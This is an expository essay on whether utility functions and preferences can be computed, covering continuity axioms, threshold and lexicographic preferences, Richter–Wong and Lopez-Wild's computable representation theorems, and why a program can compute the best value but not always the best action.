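- **The mixture axiom** of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which is the continuity axiom of the classical expected utility theorem. If Y ranks strictly between X and Z, some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse, and both give X and Z a chance greater than zero. *There are no coherence theorems* states the axiom in this form.

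The mixture axiom does not require a notion of distance between outcomes, because only the probability varies. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility and assigns utilities 1, 0.4 and 0 to X, Y and Z. A lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z has expected utility p, so the lottery is better than Y when p = 0.5 and worse when p = 0.3. This works for any three real utilities, even if very similar outcomes have very different utilities. So every agent that maximises the expected value of a real-valued utility function satisfies the axiom, whether or not the function is computable.

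A computable utility function does not guarantee the mixture axiom either. For example, an extremely cautious agent might value sure sums of money by their amount but judge a lottery by its worst possible prize. Its utility for sure outcomes is computable and continuous. It prefers £100 to £50 and £50 to nothing, but it violates the axiom because it also prefers £50 to any lottery between £100 and nothing, even one with a 99.9999% chance of £100.

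This matters for an argument made in online discussions of AI, which holds that any agent people manage to build will be computable, that computable functions are continuous, and that the agent's preferences will therefore satisfy the continuity axiom. The premises support only the claim that the agent's utility function, if it has one, is continuous. The person who made the argument soon noticed that this differs from the axiom. A critic added that an agent that violates the axiom has no utility function. That is right if "utility function" means a function whose expected value the agent maximises, though the cautious agent does have a utility function over outcomes that are certain. The critic also asked why the theorem should not count as a reason for agents to do without utility functions, and the mathematics does not settle that question.

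Lopez-Wild proves that if the outcomes form a computably compact space, such as a closed interval, and an agent maximises the expected value of a computable utility function, then its preferences over lotteries are continuous and satisfy the mixture axiom. Only the continuity depends on computability. Lopez-Wild's main theorem goes the other way, from computable preferences to a computable utility function. The paper leaves open whether compactness is necessary, but some restriction is. Suppose utility equals money, with no upper limit, and a lottery pays n² pounds with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing. As n grows, the lottery approaches a certainty of nothing by the usual measure of distance between lotteries, but its expected utility is n. The agent prefers £1 to nothing, yet it prefers every lottery after the first to £1, so its preferences are not continuous.

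The mixture axiom can also miss a jump because mixing two options moves along a straight line between them. Uyanik and Khan discuss an example from an 1884 textbook by Genocchi and Peano:

f(x, y) = 2xy² / (x² + y⁴), with f(0, 0) = 0

The function f approaches 0 as (x, y) approaches the origin along any straight line. On the curve x = y², however, f equals 1 everywhere except at the origin, where it is 0. So f is not continuous, and no program computes it. If f measured the utility of a bundle of two goods, a test that only blended bundles in varying proportions would miss the discontinuity.

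Continuity of preference can have consequences for behaviour. Uyanik and Khan cite a theorem by Schmeidler about transitive preferences on a connected space, meaning one that does not fall into separate pieces. If at least one preference is strict and the preferences are continuous in a slightly stronger sense than the one above, they must be complete. Anyone who doubts completeness therefore has reason to examine continuity too.

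### A threshold

Suppose a firm goes bankrupt unless it has at least £100 million, and its owner cares only about avoiding bankruptcy. If x is the firm's assets in millions of pounds, the owner's utility is 1 when x ≥ 100 and 0 otherwise.

This function jumps at x = 100, so no program can compute it from approximations of x. If the assets were exactly £100 million, the agent would have to confirm that x is not below 100. No approximation, however precise, can confirm this, just as none can confirm that two real numbers are equal.

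If x is a floating-point number, one line of code can return 1 when x is at least 100 and 0 otherwise, because floating-point numbers are fractions and comparing fractions is decidable. But if x comes from an earlier calculation, rounding may already have moved it across the cut-off. The code then returns the correct utility for the rounded number, but possibly the wrong one for the actual assets.

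We can repair the function by replacing the jump with a steep ramp of width w:

u(x) = min(1, max(0, 1 + (x − 100)/w))

This ramp is 0 up to 100 − w, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 100. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* gives the general rule that two computable pieces form a computable function if they have the same value at the point where they meet and that point is computable. A narrow ramp requires extra precision in x. With w = 2^-20, the program needs x to about twenty more binary places than it outputs for u.

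The ramp represents a slightly different preference from the threshold, since it gives partial credit to a firm that just misses the target. However, if money comes only in whole pennies and w is at most a penny, the two agree on every possible sum. The ramp is then unnecessary, because the agent can count the pennies and compare whole numbers.

Another option is to require only that the output be approximated from below, which Ziegler shows can make a step function computable. If utility is 1 when x is more than 100 and 0 otherwise, the agent can output 0 and switch to 1 once it has confirmed that x exceeds 100. It never has to confirm that the final answer is 0. This method does not work for the original rule, which also gives utility 1 at exactly 100.

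### Lexicographic preference

A dictionary orders words by their first letter, and by their second only when the first letters match. *Lexicographic* preferences work the same way. For example, a city might rank flood defences by the safety s they provide, and consider the money m they save only when two defences are exactly equally safe.

The plans (0.5, 3) and (0.5, 1), with safety written first, are equally safe, so the city should choose the one that saves more money. To apply that rule, a program must first confirm that the safety levels are equal. If it has only approximations of those levels, it will refine them forever and never compare the savings. If the safety levels differ, the program eventually finds the safer plan and chooses it without comparing the savings, so the savings never affect a choice that the program completes.

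No continuous utility function represents these preferences. Suppose u did, and let g be the amount by which u(0.5, 1) exceeds u(0.5, 0). Any plan with safety above 0.5 is better than both, even if it is safer by only a billionth and saves nothing. An arbitrarily small increase in safety from (0.5, 0) therefore raises utility by more than g, so u is not continuous there. If s and m range over all real numbers, no real-valued utility function represents the preferences, not even a discontinuous one. Each level of safety would need its own interval of utilities, from u(s, 0) to u(s, 1), and none of these intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other contained, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

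The preferences also violate the mixture axiom if the city judges lotteries by expected safety first. The city prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (0, 0), so the axiom requires some lottery between (1, 0) and (0, 0) to be worse than (0, 1). But every such lottery has positive expected safety, so the city prefers it to (0, 1).

The computational problem disappears if the first quantity is a whole number, such as the number of houses protected, and the agent has it exactly. Equality of whole numbers is decidable, so the agent can move on to the money. There is even a computable utility function for sure outcomes. Squeeze the money into a number strictly between 0 and 1, for instance with

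r(m) = 1/2 + m / (2 + 2|m|)

and let u = h + r(m), where h is the number of houses. One extra house then outweighs any difference in money, and money decides between plans that protect the same number of houses.

When outcomes are uncertain, a city that compared expected houses first would again have to confirm exact ties. If a plan protects a house with probability p, the expected number of houses protected is p, which may be any real number between 0 and 1. The city could avoid this by maximising the expected value of u, but it would then no longer be strictly lexicographic, since it would accept a tiny risk to one house in return for enough money.

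### The button that may never be pressed

An outcome may also be an endless history. Suppose each day in a history is 1 if an agent presses a button that day and 0 if not. A history has utility 1 if the agent ever presses the button, and 0 otherwise. If two histories agree on the first L days and differ on the next, the distance between them is 2^-L, so histories that agree for longer are closer.

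The history with no press has utility 0. A history whose first press comes on day N + 1 has utility 1, but it matches the no-press history for the first N days. As N grows, these histories get arbitrarily close to the no-press history, so the utility function is discontinuous there. A program whose input so far contains no press must either wait forever or give an answer that a later press could prove wrong.

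The function becomes computable if the value is discounted by 1% a day, so that a first press on day t is worth 0.99^t. After 458 days without a press, the history can be worth at most 0.99^459, which is just under 0.01, so the program can output 0 with an error below 0.01. Unlike the original function, the discounted one makes an early press worth more than a late one.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise an objective, which assigns a score to each infinite history. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that for every computable objective and every ε > 0, a program can calculate a horizon H such that any two histories that agree for their first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

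One horizon is enough for all histories because each step has only finitely many possibilities. If the scoring program could still be reading after arbitrarily long finite histories, those histories would form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point. Such a tree contains an endless path, and the program would never score that history.

An agent can therefore ignore everything after step H and solve a finite problem. So some algorithm learns, with high probability, a policy within any chosen tolerance of the best, and we can set a limit on its computation in advance without knowing how the environment behaves. Discounted reward meets the condition. Yang and colleagues proved earlier that no algorithm can offer this guarantee for infinite-horizon objectives in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One such objective is "the agent eventually presses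 the button". Computability is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, since they also construct a learnable objective that does not meet their condition.

### Should utilities over worlds be computable?

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) suggests that the button may reveal a fault in the requirement of computability rather than in the design of the utility function. The essay argues against *reductive utility*, the view that a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences come from a utility function on such worlds, and that this function is computable. Demski's version of the button is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. On any given day the agent is happy to wait one more day, but waiting forever is the worst result. If this is a legitimate preference, reductive utility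 is too strict, because it excludes the preference merely for being discontinuous.

Demski's alternative is a theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and expected utilities directly to *events*, such as "I press the button this week". Complete worlds need not exist in the theory. The expected utilities must only fit together. If A and B cannot both happen, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

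U(A or B) = (P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button and 2^-(t+1) to first pressing it on day t. After N days without a press, the probability that the agent will ever press it is 1/(1 + 2^N). The expected utility of carrying on this way is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −7.8 after three. Pressing the button is worth 10, so the agent presses it at once. The agent can easily calculate all these numbers as fractions, although no program computes the utility of a complete history.

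A review published with the essay expresses doubt that agents need uncomputable utilities, and recommends understanding the computable case before generalising. It also questions whether moving to events makes such utilities manageable. In its counterexample, coin flips at the beginning of time determine a random program, and the button goes down on day n if that program halts after n steps. The probability of any finite stretch of history is computable, because one can run the possible programs for as many steps as there are days in that stretch. But the probability that the button *ever* goes down is the probability that a random program halts, which is known as Chaitin's constant. It is uncomputable, because sufficiently good approximations to it would make the halting problem solvable.

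The two examples differ in what the agent knows about the distant future. In Demski's, it can calculate exactly how much probability remains for a later press. In the reviewer's, it can add up the probabilities of the programs that have halted so far, but it has no general way to bound the probability of those that will halt later. It can therefore compute better and better lower bounds on its expected utility, but it can't generally tell how close they are to the true value. The agent will eventually find out if a sure alternative is worth less than the gamble, but it may never be able to confirm that the alternative is worth more.

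Demski anticipates part of the difficulty. He proposes handling such beliefs with *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and revising them so that nobody can easily exploit them through bets. But he concedes that if waiting has some real benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while still believing it would eventually press it. In a later comment, Demski says the essay presented a false dichotomy, because one can define utility on worlds without requiring it to be computable, and the case for defining beliefs and utilities on events does not depend on computability.

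Demski's example shows that an agent can act sensibly on a discontinuous utility function when it has the right probabilities. The reviewer's example is a strong objection to any broader claim, because an agent with a computable probability distribution over histories may still be unable to compute the expected utilities it needs.

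## Deriving a computable utility function from preferences

The classical proofs of representation theorems show that a utility function exists for an agent's preferences, but not how to compute it. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) translates the classical expected utility theorem into Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A proof that passes this check may still define the utilities by a step that no program can carry out, such as taking the greatest lower bound of an arbitrary infinite set. If the agent's strict preferences are semi-decidable, however, a program that computes the utilities from the preferences often exists, both for bundles of goods and for lotteries.

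### Computable preferences over goods

The economists Richter and Wong write in *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, "I can't use a preference that I can't compute". Their *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* (1996) studies a consumer who ranks bundles of goods in which every quantity is a nonnegative computable real number. They call the consumer's strict preference *computable* if it is semi-decidable, meaning that there is a program that takes the codes of any two bundles x and y and confirms that x is better exactly when it is. The preference must also be asymmetric, meaning that no two bundles are each better than the other, and negatively transitive, which is the economists' version of cotransitivity.

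Their theorem shows that every computable utility function represents a computable strict preference and, conversely, that every computable strict preference has a computable utility function u, with u(x) > u(y) exactly when the consumer prefers x to y.

The first direction is easy because a program can compute the codes of two bundles' utilities from the codes of the bundles, then run the comparison algorithm on them. The second would also be easy if u did not have to be computable, because there are only countably many computable bundles and Georg Cantor's method for countable orderings assigns them suitable numbers one at a time. But that method requires deciding whether two bundles are tied, and Richter and Wong point out that indifference is generally not computable even when strict preference is.

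The theorem does not assume continuity, which follows from its other conditions. Continuity here means that if the consumer prefers x to y, it also prefers every bundle close enough to x to every bundle close enough to y. When programs read code, semi-decidability alone would not guarantee this, since Friedberg gave an example of a confirmable property that does not correspond to an open set. Richter and Wong note that computable relations need not be continuous in general, and that asymmetry and negative transitivity make the preference relation continuous.

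This continuity is weaker than the kind economists normally assume. How close is close enough depends on the bundle, and even within a bounded region there may be no single distance that works everywhere, as with Aberth's ever steeper peaks. *Uniform Continuity Properties of Preference Relations* (Bridges, 2008) shows that, on a compact space, getting from continuity at each point to a uniform version requires the *anti-Specker property*, a constructive form of compactness. That property fails if all numbers are computable, because of sequences like Specker's.

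### Building the function from strict comparisons

The economist Gerard Debreu's standard construction assigns numbers to a countable list of bundles and obtains the utilities of all the others as limits. Richter and Wong follow this plan but use only strict preference. Using "at least as good as" would be no better than using indifference, because confirming that x is at least as good as y means confirming that y is not better, and a program generally cannot do that when the two are tied.

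If the consumer is indifferent among all bundles, any constant function will do. Otherwise the construction goes as follows.

1. Run the preference program on all pairs of bundles with fractional quantities, in parallel, and list each pair (a, b) for which it confirms that a is better than b.
2. For each listed pair, search for a bundle v, again with fractional quantities, that is worse than a, better than b, and strictly better or worse than every v chosen earlier. Accept the first candidate for which the program confirms all of this.
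3. Give the chosen bundles the fractions between 0 and 1 as labels, in the same order as the preferences. No two chosen bundles are tied, so the program can always find out which of two is better.
4. To compute u(x), compare x with all the chosen bundles in parallel. The lowest label of any bundle confirmed to be better than x is an upper bound on u(x), and the highest label of any bundle confirmed to be worse is a lower bound. Stop when the bounds are close enough together.

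If a candidate in step 2 is tied with an earlier choice, the test comparing them never finishes, but the program keeps testing other candidates in parallel.

The search succeeds because whenever the consumer strictly prefers a bundle x to a bundle y, some other bundle ranks between them. Suppose none did. By negative transitivity, every bundle on the straight line from x to y would be either better than y or worse than x, and none could be both. A program could then classify the midpoint, discard half of the line, and repeat, always keeping one end that is better than y and one that is worse than x. The two ends would approach a single bundle z, which must also belong to one of the two classes. By continuity, all bundles close enough to z would belong to the same class, eventually including both ends. One end would then be in both classes, which is a contradiction, so some bundle must rank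 between x and y. Repeating the argument produces as many differently ranked bundles as the construction needs.

Suppose x is exactly as good as a chosen bundle with the label 0.5. The program never finishes comparing the two, but it eventually confirms that x is worse than the bundle labelled 0.51 and better than the one labelled 0.49, and later does the same for labels closer to 0.5. It can therefore compute u(x) to any accuracy.

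### When no computable utility function exists

Debreu's theorem guarantees a continuous utility function for any complete, transitive and continuous preference over bundles of goods. Bridges and Richman's *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (1991) gives a counterexample to the computable analogue ("recursive" is an older word for computable). Richter and Wong's *Computable preference and utility* (2000), the journal version of their theorem, cites this counterexample. The two results are compatible, since the counterexample must lack at least one of Richter and Wong's assumptions: a semi-decidable strict preference, asymmetry, negative transitivity, or a domain containing all the computable bundles. This doesn't establish which assumption it lacks, but dropping semi-decidability is enough to produce a counterexample.

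Suppose someone wants as much water as possible up to s litres and doesn't care about any amount beyond that. This person prefers x litres to y litres exactly when x > y and y < s. Let s be an uncomputable number between 1 and 2 that is the limit of a rising sequence of fractions s_1, s_2, … that a program can list, like Specker's. To confirm that y < s, a program can list the sequence until a term exceeds y. The preference is therefore computable, so by Richter and Wong's theorem it has a computable utility function.

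The obvious candidate is min(x, s), but it is not computable, because it gives two litres the utility s. This function works instead:

u(x) = Σ 2^-k · min(x, s_k), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Each term is computable, and the later terms shrink fast enough for a program to bound the error from omitting them, so the sum is computable. When x is below s, some s_k is above x, so a little more water raises at least one term. Beyond s, more water doesn't change any term. The sum therefore ranks all amounts of water the same way as the other function, which is not computable.

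Now replace s with t = 3 − s, which is also between 1 and 2. A program can approximate t from above but not from below. The preferences are still complete, transitive and continuous, and min(x, t) is a continuous utility function for them, as Debreu's theorem guarantees. But no utility function for them is computable. If one were, a program could confirm for every fraction q below t that q + 1 litres is better than q litres, and so it could approximate t from below, which is impossible.

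Even when a utility function is computable, a familiar formula for it may not provide a way to compute it. Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn measure the utility of a bundle by the distance from some fixed bundle to the nearest bundle that is at least as good as the one being measured. In ordinary mathematics this distance exists, but a program has to calculate it. *The Constructive Theory of Preference Relations on a Locally Compact Space II* (Bridges, 1994) gives calculating such distances as an example of a problem that arises naturally only in the constructive theory. The paper also proves a version of Arrow and Hahn's theorem for certain preferences, on sets of bundles that contain the straight line between any two of their members.

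### Lopez-Wild's theorem for lotteries

A utility function for bundles of goods only has to put them in the right order, so there are many candidates to search for a computable one. There are far fewer when the agent maximises the function's expected value, because the function must also rank lotteries correctly. Lopez-Wild circulated a computable version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a preprint in 2024 and has since published it in a journal.

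The outcomes in this theorem may form any space whose members a program can approximate from a fixed list, with computable distances between the listed outcomes. The real line is an example, with the fractions as the list. A *simple* lottery has finitely many possible outcomes, all from the list, and their probabilities are fractions. Lopez-Wild calls a preference relation over lotteries *computable continuous* if it meets two conditions:

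- For any lottery, the strictly better lotteries form an open region, and so do the strictly worse ones.
- For any simple lottery, a program can list small regions that together contain exactly the lotteries strictly better than it, and another program can do the same for those strictly worse.

The second condition is a form of semi-decidability. It covers only comparisons with simple lotteries, so the definition has to include continuity separately, whereas Richter and Wong could derive it.

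The theorem adds the classical axioms that preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and the mixture axiom. If the preferences are also computable continuous, then there is a computable utility function on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility.

The preprint states the mixture axiom with "at least as good as" throughout, which is too strong. If Q is tied with R and both are better than P, the axiom would require some lottery that gives P with positive probability and R otherwise to be at least as good as Q. Independence and continuity rule that out. If stated with strict preferences, the axiom follows from the continuity condition, so the error does not affect the result.

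The utility function is unique apart from its zero and its unit. If u and u* are two computable utility functions for the same preferences, then u* = a·u + b, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, where a = 1.8 and b = 32. In the computable version, a and b are computable as well. If the agent prefers S to R, then

a = (u*(S) − u*(R)) / (u(S) − u(R)),

and both differences are computable. (If the agent is indifferent among all lotteries, both functions are constant and only b matters.) Multiplying u by an uncomputable positive number gives a function that still represents the preferences, but no program computes it.

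The water drinker shows how restrictive this is, because an agent's preferences can be computable between sure amounts but not between gambles. Suppose the drinker maximises the expected value of min(x, s), with s approximable only from below. Preferences between sure amounts are computable, as before. But suppose the drinker must choose between one litre for certain and a lottery that gives two litres with probability p and otherwise nothing. The lottery's expected utility is p · s, so the drinker prefers the sure litre exactly when s < 1/p. If a program could confirm this preference whenever it held, it could approximate s from above, and s would be computable. The sum that worked for sure amounts does not help here, because it has a different shape from min(x, s) and would change the drinker's attitude to risk.

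### Calibrating a utility

The classical proof takes two lotteries R and S, with S strictly better, and assigns utility 0 to R and 1 to S. The utility of a lottery Q ranked between them is the probability α at which the agent is indifferent between Q and a mixture that gives S with probability α and R otherwise. Lopez-Wild observes that the proof shows that exactly one such α exists but not how to compute it.

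A program that searched directly for the point of indifference could get stuck on its first comparison. Suppose Q is worth exactly 1/2 and the program starts by comparing it with the half-and-half mixture to determine which half of the scale to discard. The comparison never finishes, and the fact that it is still running is not enough to establish indifference.

The program should compare Q with two mixtures at once, one worth 1/3 and one worth 2/3, and wait until it confirms either that Q is better than the first or that Q is worse than the second. By cotransitivity, at least one of these is true, so the program will eventually confirm one. If Q is better than the first mixture, its value lies between 1/3 and 1. If Q is worse than the second, its value lies between 0 and 2/3. Either result rules out a third of the scale, and the program can repeat the step on the rest.

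For a Q worth 1/2, the first four steps might go like this:

| Interval known to contain the value | Mixtures compared with Q | First confirmed result | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.333 and 0.667 | better than 0.333 | 0.333 to 1 |
| 0.333 to 1 | 0.556 and 0.778 | worse than 0.778 | 0.333 to 0.778 |
| 0.333 to 0.778 | 0.481 and 0.630 | worse than 0.630 | 0.333 to 0.630 |
| 0.333 to 0.630 | 0.432 and 0.531 | better than 0.432 | 0.432 to 0.630 |

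In the first, third and fourth steps, both results are true, and the program uses whichever it confirms first. The intervals therefore depend on how quickly each comparison runs, but they always contain 1/2. After k steps the interval has length (2/3)^k, which is below 0.01 after twelve steps and below 0.001 after eighteen.

Suppose instead that Q is worth exactly 1/3. The comparison with the first mixture never finishes, but the program still confirms that Q is worse than the second mixture and continues, because Q can tie with at most one of the two.

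Lotteries outside the scale need one more step, which Lopez-Wild's proof also uses. If Q is better than S, the program mixes Q with R until the mixture is about as good as S. For instance, a lottery worth 3 matches S when it has probability 1/3 in the mixture. If Q is worse than R, the program mixes Q with S until the mixture is about as good as R. A lottery worth −1/2 matches R when it has probability 2/3. In both cases, the program can approach the matching probability through strict comparisons, as before.

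The program must start with a pair of lotteries R and S where S is known to be better. It can search the simple lotteries for such a pair. The search succeeds if the agent has any strict preference, but runs forever if the agent is indifferent among all lotteries. Lopez-Wild treats the indifferent agent as a separate case, which classical logic permits, while Prasad needs an additional axiom, minimal comparability, to separate the two cases.

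### Why the utilities must be bounded

Lopez-Wild presents the theorem as a way to compute utilities for agents with preferences over all probability distributions on the real numbers, but it covers only agents whose utilities are bounded. The lotteries that pay n² pounds with probability 1/n make preferences discontinuous for an agent whose utility is linear in money, and similar lotteries do the same for any utility function that is unbounded above or below. The theorem therefore excludes linear and logarithmic utility, although both are standard in economics and give well-defined expected utilities for many ordinary lotteries.

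Boundedness also largely settles Lopez-Wild's open question of whether the partial converse, from computable utilities to computable continuous preferences, needs a computably compact space of outcomes. A space is *computably compact* if, whenever a computable sequence of open regions covers it, a program can find finitely many of those regions that also cover it.

The proof uses compactness only to bound the utility function. Given a computable bound, a theorem by Hoyrup and Rojas shows that expected utility is a computable function of the lottery, and the rest of the proof follows. Every bounded function has a whole-number bound, which is computable, so the converse holds for every bounded computable utility function, even if the space is not compact. For example, it holds for the utility x / (1 + |x|) on the real line.

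### Predicting what an agent will do

Lopez-Wild's main use for the theorem is descriptive. An economist with access to an agent's strict preferences can compute the utility function from them and then predict which of two lotteries the agent prefers whenever their expected utilities differ.

However, a choice does not confirm a strict preference. If an agent always chose an option at least as good as the alternative, choosing Q over the half-and-half mixture would show that Q was worth at least 1/2, and an observer could halve the interval with every choice. But no program can do this for every pair of options, as the argument about the sign of a number showed. Any program must sometimes fail to answer or choose the worse option, so an observer who trusted every choice could discard the half of the interval that contained the true value.

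A real economist also has only finitely many observations. Suppose each one records a purchase, the prices and the consumer's income. The consumer *reveals* a preference for x over y by buying x when y was affordable. The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference states that no chain of such preferences leads back to where it began. Richter and Wong prove that if a finite set of observations satisfies the axiom, and the consumer spent the whole income each time, then some computable utility function accounts for every purchase. So such observations can never show that a consumer's utilities are uncomputable, and an economist can assume a computable utility function without fitting the data any worse.

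This no longer holds for infinitely many observations. In an example that Richter and Wong take from Leonid Hurwicz and Richter, a consumer's demand is computable and satisfies the Strong Axiom. The consumer reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y, and for y over every bundle in a sequence that approaches x. Any utility function for this consumer must put u(y) below u(x) but above the utility of every bundle in the sequence. The function therefore jumps at x and is not computable.

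Even a correct utility function omits a good deal about the agent. MacIver (2021), in *A round-tripping problem with expected utility theory*, argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem loses information, so nobody can reconstruct the original decision procedure from its output. Agents that compute their choices may also have the same utility function but take very different amounts of time over the same comparison, and they may behave differently when two options are tied. Lopez-Wild concedes that a working economist needs an efficient algorithm and leaves finding one to future work. Another open question is whether Savage's theorem has a computable version. That theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from choices, so it applies to events with no known odds, such as elections.

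### Norms of rationality

Many philosophers read expected utility theory as an account of how an agent *should* choose. A common defence is that the axioms are requirements of rationality and anyone who satisfies them chooses as an expected utility maximiser would. Critics reply that the theory is too demanding for finite agents. Lopez-Wild proposes computability as a middle way between unlimited ideal agents and agents with tight limits on time and memory.

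The theorem answers part of the criticism. An agent that satisfies the axioms, and whose strict preferences are semi-decidable in the required sense, does not need uncomputable utilities to count as an expected utility maximiser. This fits an undemanding version of the norm that Lopez-Wild quotes from the philosopher James Joyce. On Joyce's view, agents need not calculate anything, but a third party who knew their preferences should be able to represent them as maximising expected utility. The theorem gives conditions under which that third party could be a computer program.

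The theorem does much less to answer critics of completeness, because it still assumes that any two lotteries are strictly ranked or exactly tied, even though the agent may never find out which. Someone who believes that saving one parent is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to saving the other will reject this assumption whether or not the utilities are computable.

The theorem also does not make computability a requirement of rationality. The drinker who maximises the expected value of min(x, s) satisfies all the classical axioms. No program could implement exactly those preferences, but it is hard to see how that makes the drinker irrational.

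## Why the best value can be computed but the best action cannot

An agent with a computable utility function can calculate each option's utility to any accuracy, but to act it must also pick an option. The *maximum* is the highest utility available, and an *argmax* is an action that has it. If action A has utility 3 and action B has utility 5, the maximum is 5 and the argmax is B. A program can always compute the maximum of two computable utilities without first finding the best action, but no program can always find an action that attains the maximum.

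### Computing the highest utility

For any two real numbers,

max(x, y) = (x + y + |x − y|) / 2

The formula takes the midpoint between x and y and adds half the distance between them, which gives the larger number. For 3 and 5 it gives (8 + 2)/2 = 5. Every operation turns computable numbers into computable numbers, and no step requires knowing which of the two is larger. Katayama uses this formula for utilities stored as signed binary digits, and handles any finite set of actions by taking maxima two at a time.

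If a program has a fraction within 2^-n of each action's utility, the larger fraction is within 2^-n of the larger utility. Suppose action A is worth 0.500 and action B is worth 0.501, and the program has the fractions 0.501 for A and 0.500 for B, each accurate to within 0.001. The program correctly reports a maximum of 0.501, even though the larger fraction belongs to A, the worse action.

If action A's utility stays at 0.5 while action B's rises gradually from 0.4 to 0.6, the best value stays at 0.5 until B catches up and then rises with B. It never jumps, but the best action switches abruptly from A to B.

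A program can also compute the maximum utility when the actions form a continuum, such as the settings of a dial from 0 to 1. If it can compute the utility of any setting from approximations to that setting, it can find a grid so fine that utility hardly varies between neighbouring points and take the highest value on the grid. Boche, Pohl and Poor (2025), in *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees*, note that one program does this for all computable continuous functions on a given range. They add that knowing the optimal value may not help find the point that attains it, though the point usually matters more in practice.

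### MacIver's topological argument

MacIver's essay *Physical and Topological Limitations to Rational Choice* argues that no physical agent can choose as expected utility theory requires. Suppose an agent compares any two lotteries u and v over a fixed, finite set of outcomes and always answers that u is better, that v is better, or that it is indifferent.

1. The agent answers after finitely many observations, each with some margin of error.
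2. Any pair of lotteries close enough to u and v could have produced the same observations, so it must get the same answer. The answer is therefore a continuous function of the pair.
3. The pairs of lotteries form a connected space, because one can get from any pair to any other by changing the probabilities gradually.
4. The three possible answers are separate points, and a continuous function from a connected space to separate points is constant.
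5. The agent must be indifferent between a lottery and itself. It is therefore indifferent between all lotteries.

Step 4 holds because the answer cannot change along a path from one pair to another. If it did, some pair on the path would have pairs with different answers arbitrarily close to it. This contradicts step 2, by which all pairs close enough to a given pair get the same answer as that pair.

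Dropping the third answer and accepting any answer when the lotteries are tied doesn't help, because the agent would still give the same answer for every pair, and so be wrong for some.

The argument makes four assumptions: the agent has only approximations of the probabilities, it always answers, its answer depends only on the two lotteries, and the lotteries may be tied. The first can hold even if the agent has unlimited computing power. MacIver allows the agent to be logically omniscient, but it still can't see the exact probabilities.

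In *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* (2018), Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues study what happens without the second or third assumption. They design programming tools for safety-critical software that must make decisions based on real numbers. One of their programs determines whether a number is positive or negative but gives no answer for 0. Another always gives an answer, but for numbers between −ε and ε it may return either one, depending on which approximations it receives.

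Even without the third assumption, a program cannot always choose the best action. If both utilities look like 1/2, the program must pick an action after reading finitely many fractions, and the other action could still turn out to be better, as in the earlier argument about reporting ties. The second program of Sherman and colleagues avoids this problem only because it is allowed errors smaller than ε.

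Without tied pairs, the space splits into one piece where u is better and one where v is better, and the comparison algorithm always stops. MacIver sees three difficulties with this solution. The agent would need to know in advance that it will never face a tie, even between a lottery and itself. The precision it needs also grows without limit as the lotteries approach a tie. Finally, the continuity axiom of the expected utility theorem relies on indifference. This last objection is the weakest, because one can state the axiom with strict preferences, and the calibration method described earlier computes utilities from strict comparisons alone. MacIver prefers an agent whose probability of choosing each option varies continuously.

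MacIver concludes that total indifference is the only complete ranking a physical agent can express. That is too strong if expressing a ranking means acting on it whenever there is a strict preference, because an agent with a computable utility function can do that. MacIver's argument shows only that the agent can't also answer correctly whenever there is a tie.

### A proof that covers agents with the code

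An agent cannot do better by reading the programs for its utilities. This follows from applying the earlier argument about the sign of a number to the difference between two utilities. For each candidate program, that argument constructs a number on which the program fails. Another proof gives a single list of choices on which every candidate fails at least once.

For each program e, consider what happens when e runs with its own text as input, and define two utilities:

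- A is worth 1/2 + 2^-k if e stops at step k with output 0, and 1/2 otherwise.
- B is worth 1/2 + 2^-k if e stops at step k with output 1, and 1/2 otherwise.

Both values are computable, like the number in the halting proof. A is the only best action if e outputs 0, and B is the only best action if e outputs 1. Otherwise, the actions are tied and either choice is correct.

Suppose a program C, given the code for any two utilities, always stops and returns a best action. Let d be the program that takes the text of any program e, runs C on the choice defined by e, and outputs 1 if C returns A and 0 if C returns B. Since C always stops, so does d. Suppose d runs on its own text. If C returns A for the choice defined by d, then d outputs 1, which makes B strictly better. If C returns B, then d outputs 0, which makes A strictly better. C returns the worse action in both cases, so it can't exist.

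In effect, C would sort all programs into two groups, putting those that output 0 on their own text in one and those that output 1 in the other. The rest could go in either. Two sets are *recursively inseparable* if no program that always stops can separate them in this way. The textbook *Algèbre commutative Méthodes constructives* (2016) lists the claim that one can always separate two sequences with no value in common as a form of LLPO, the principle that of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Its English edition, *Commutative algebra* (2016), notes that no mechanical procedure can realise it.

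### Elimination without a known survivor

Crook and Pauly (2021), in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, identify LLPO with solving a game that has one player and two options. (With more players, finding an equilibrium is harder.) For n options, the corresponding problem is *closed choice* on n points. A process rules out options one by one, at unpredictable times, but never all of them. The task is to name an option that it will never rule out.

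An agent can turn the search for a best action into a problem of this kind by comparing all pairs of actions in parallel and ruling out an action once it confirms that another is better. The actions it never rules out are exactly the best ones. If three actions are worth 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, the agent rules out the third by round 4 of the comparison algorithm. It rules out nothing more after that, but it has no general way to tell that it has finished.

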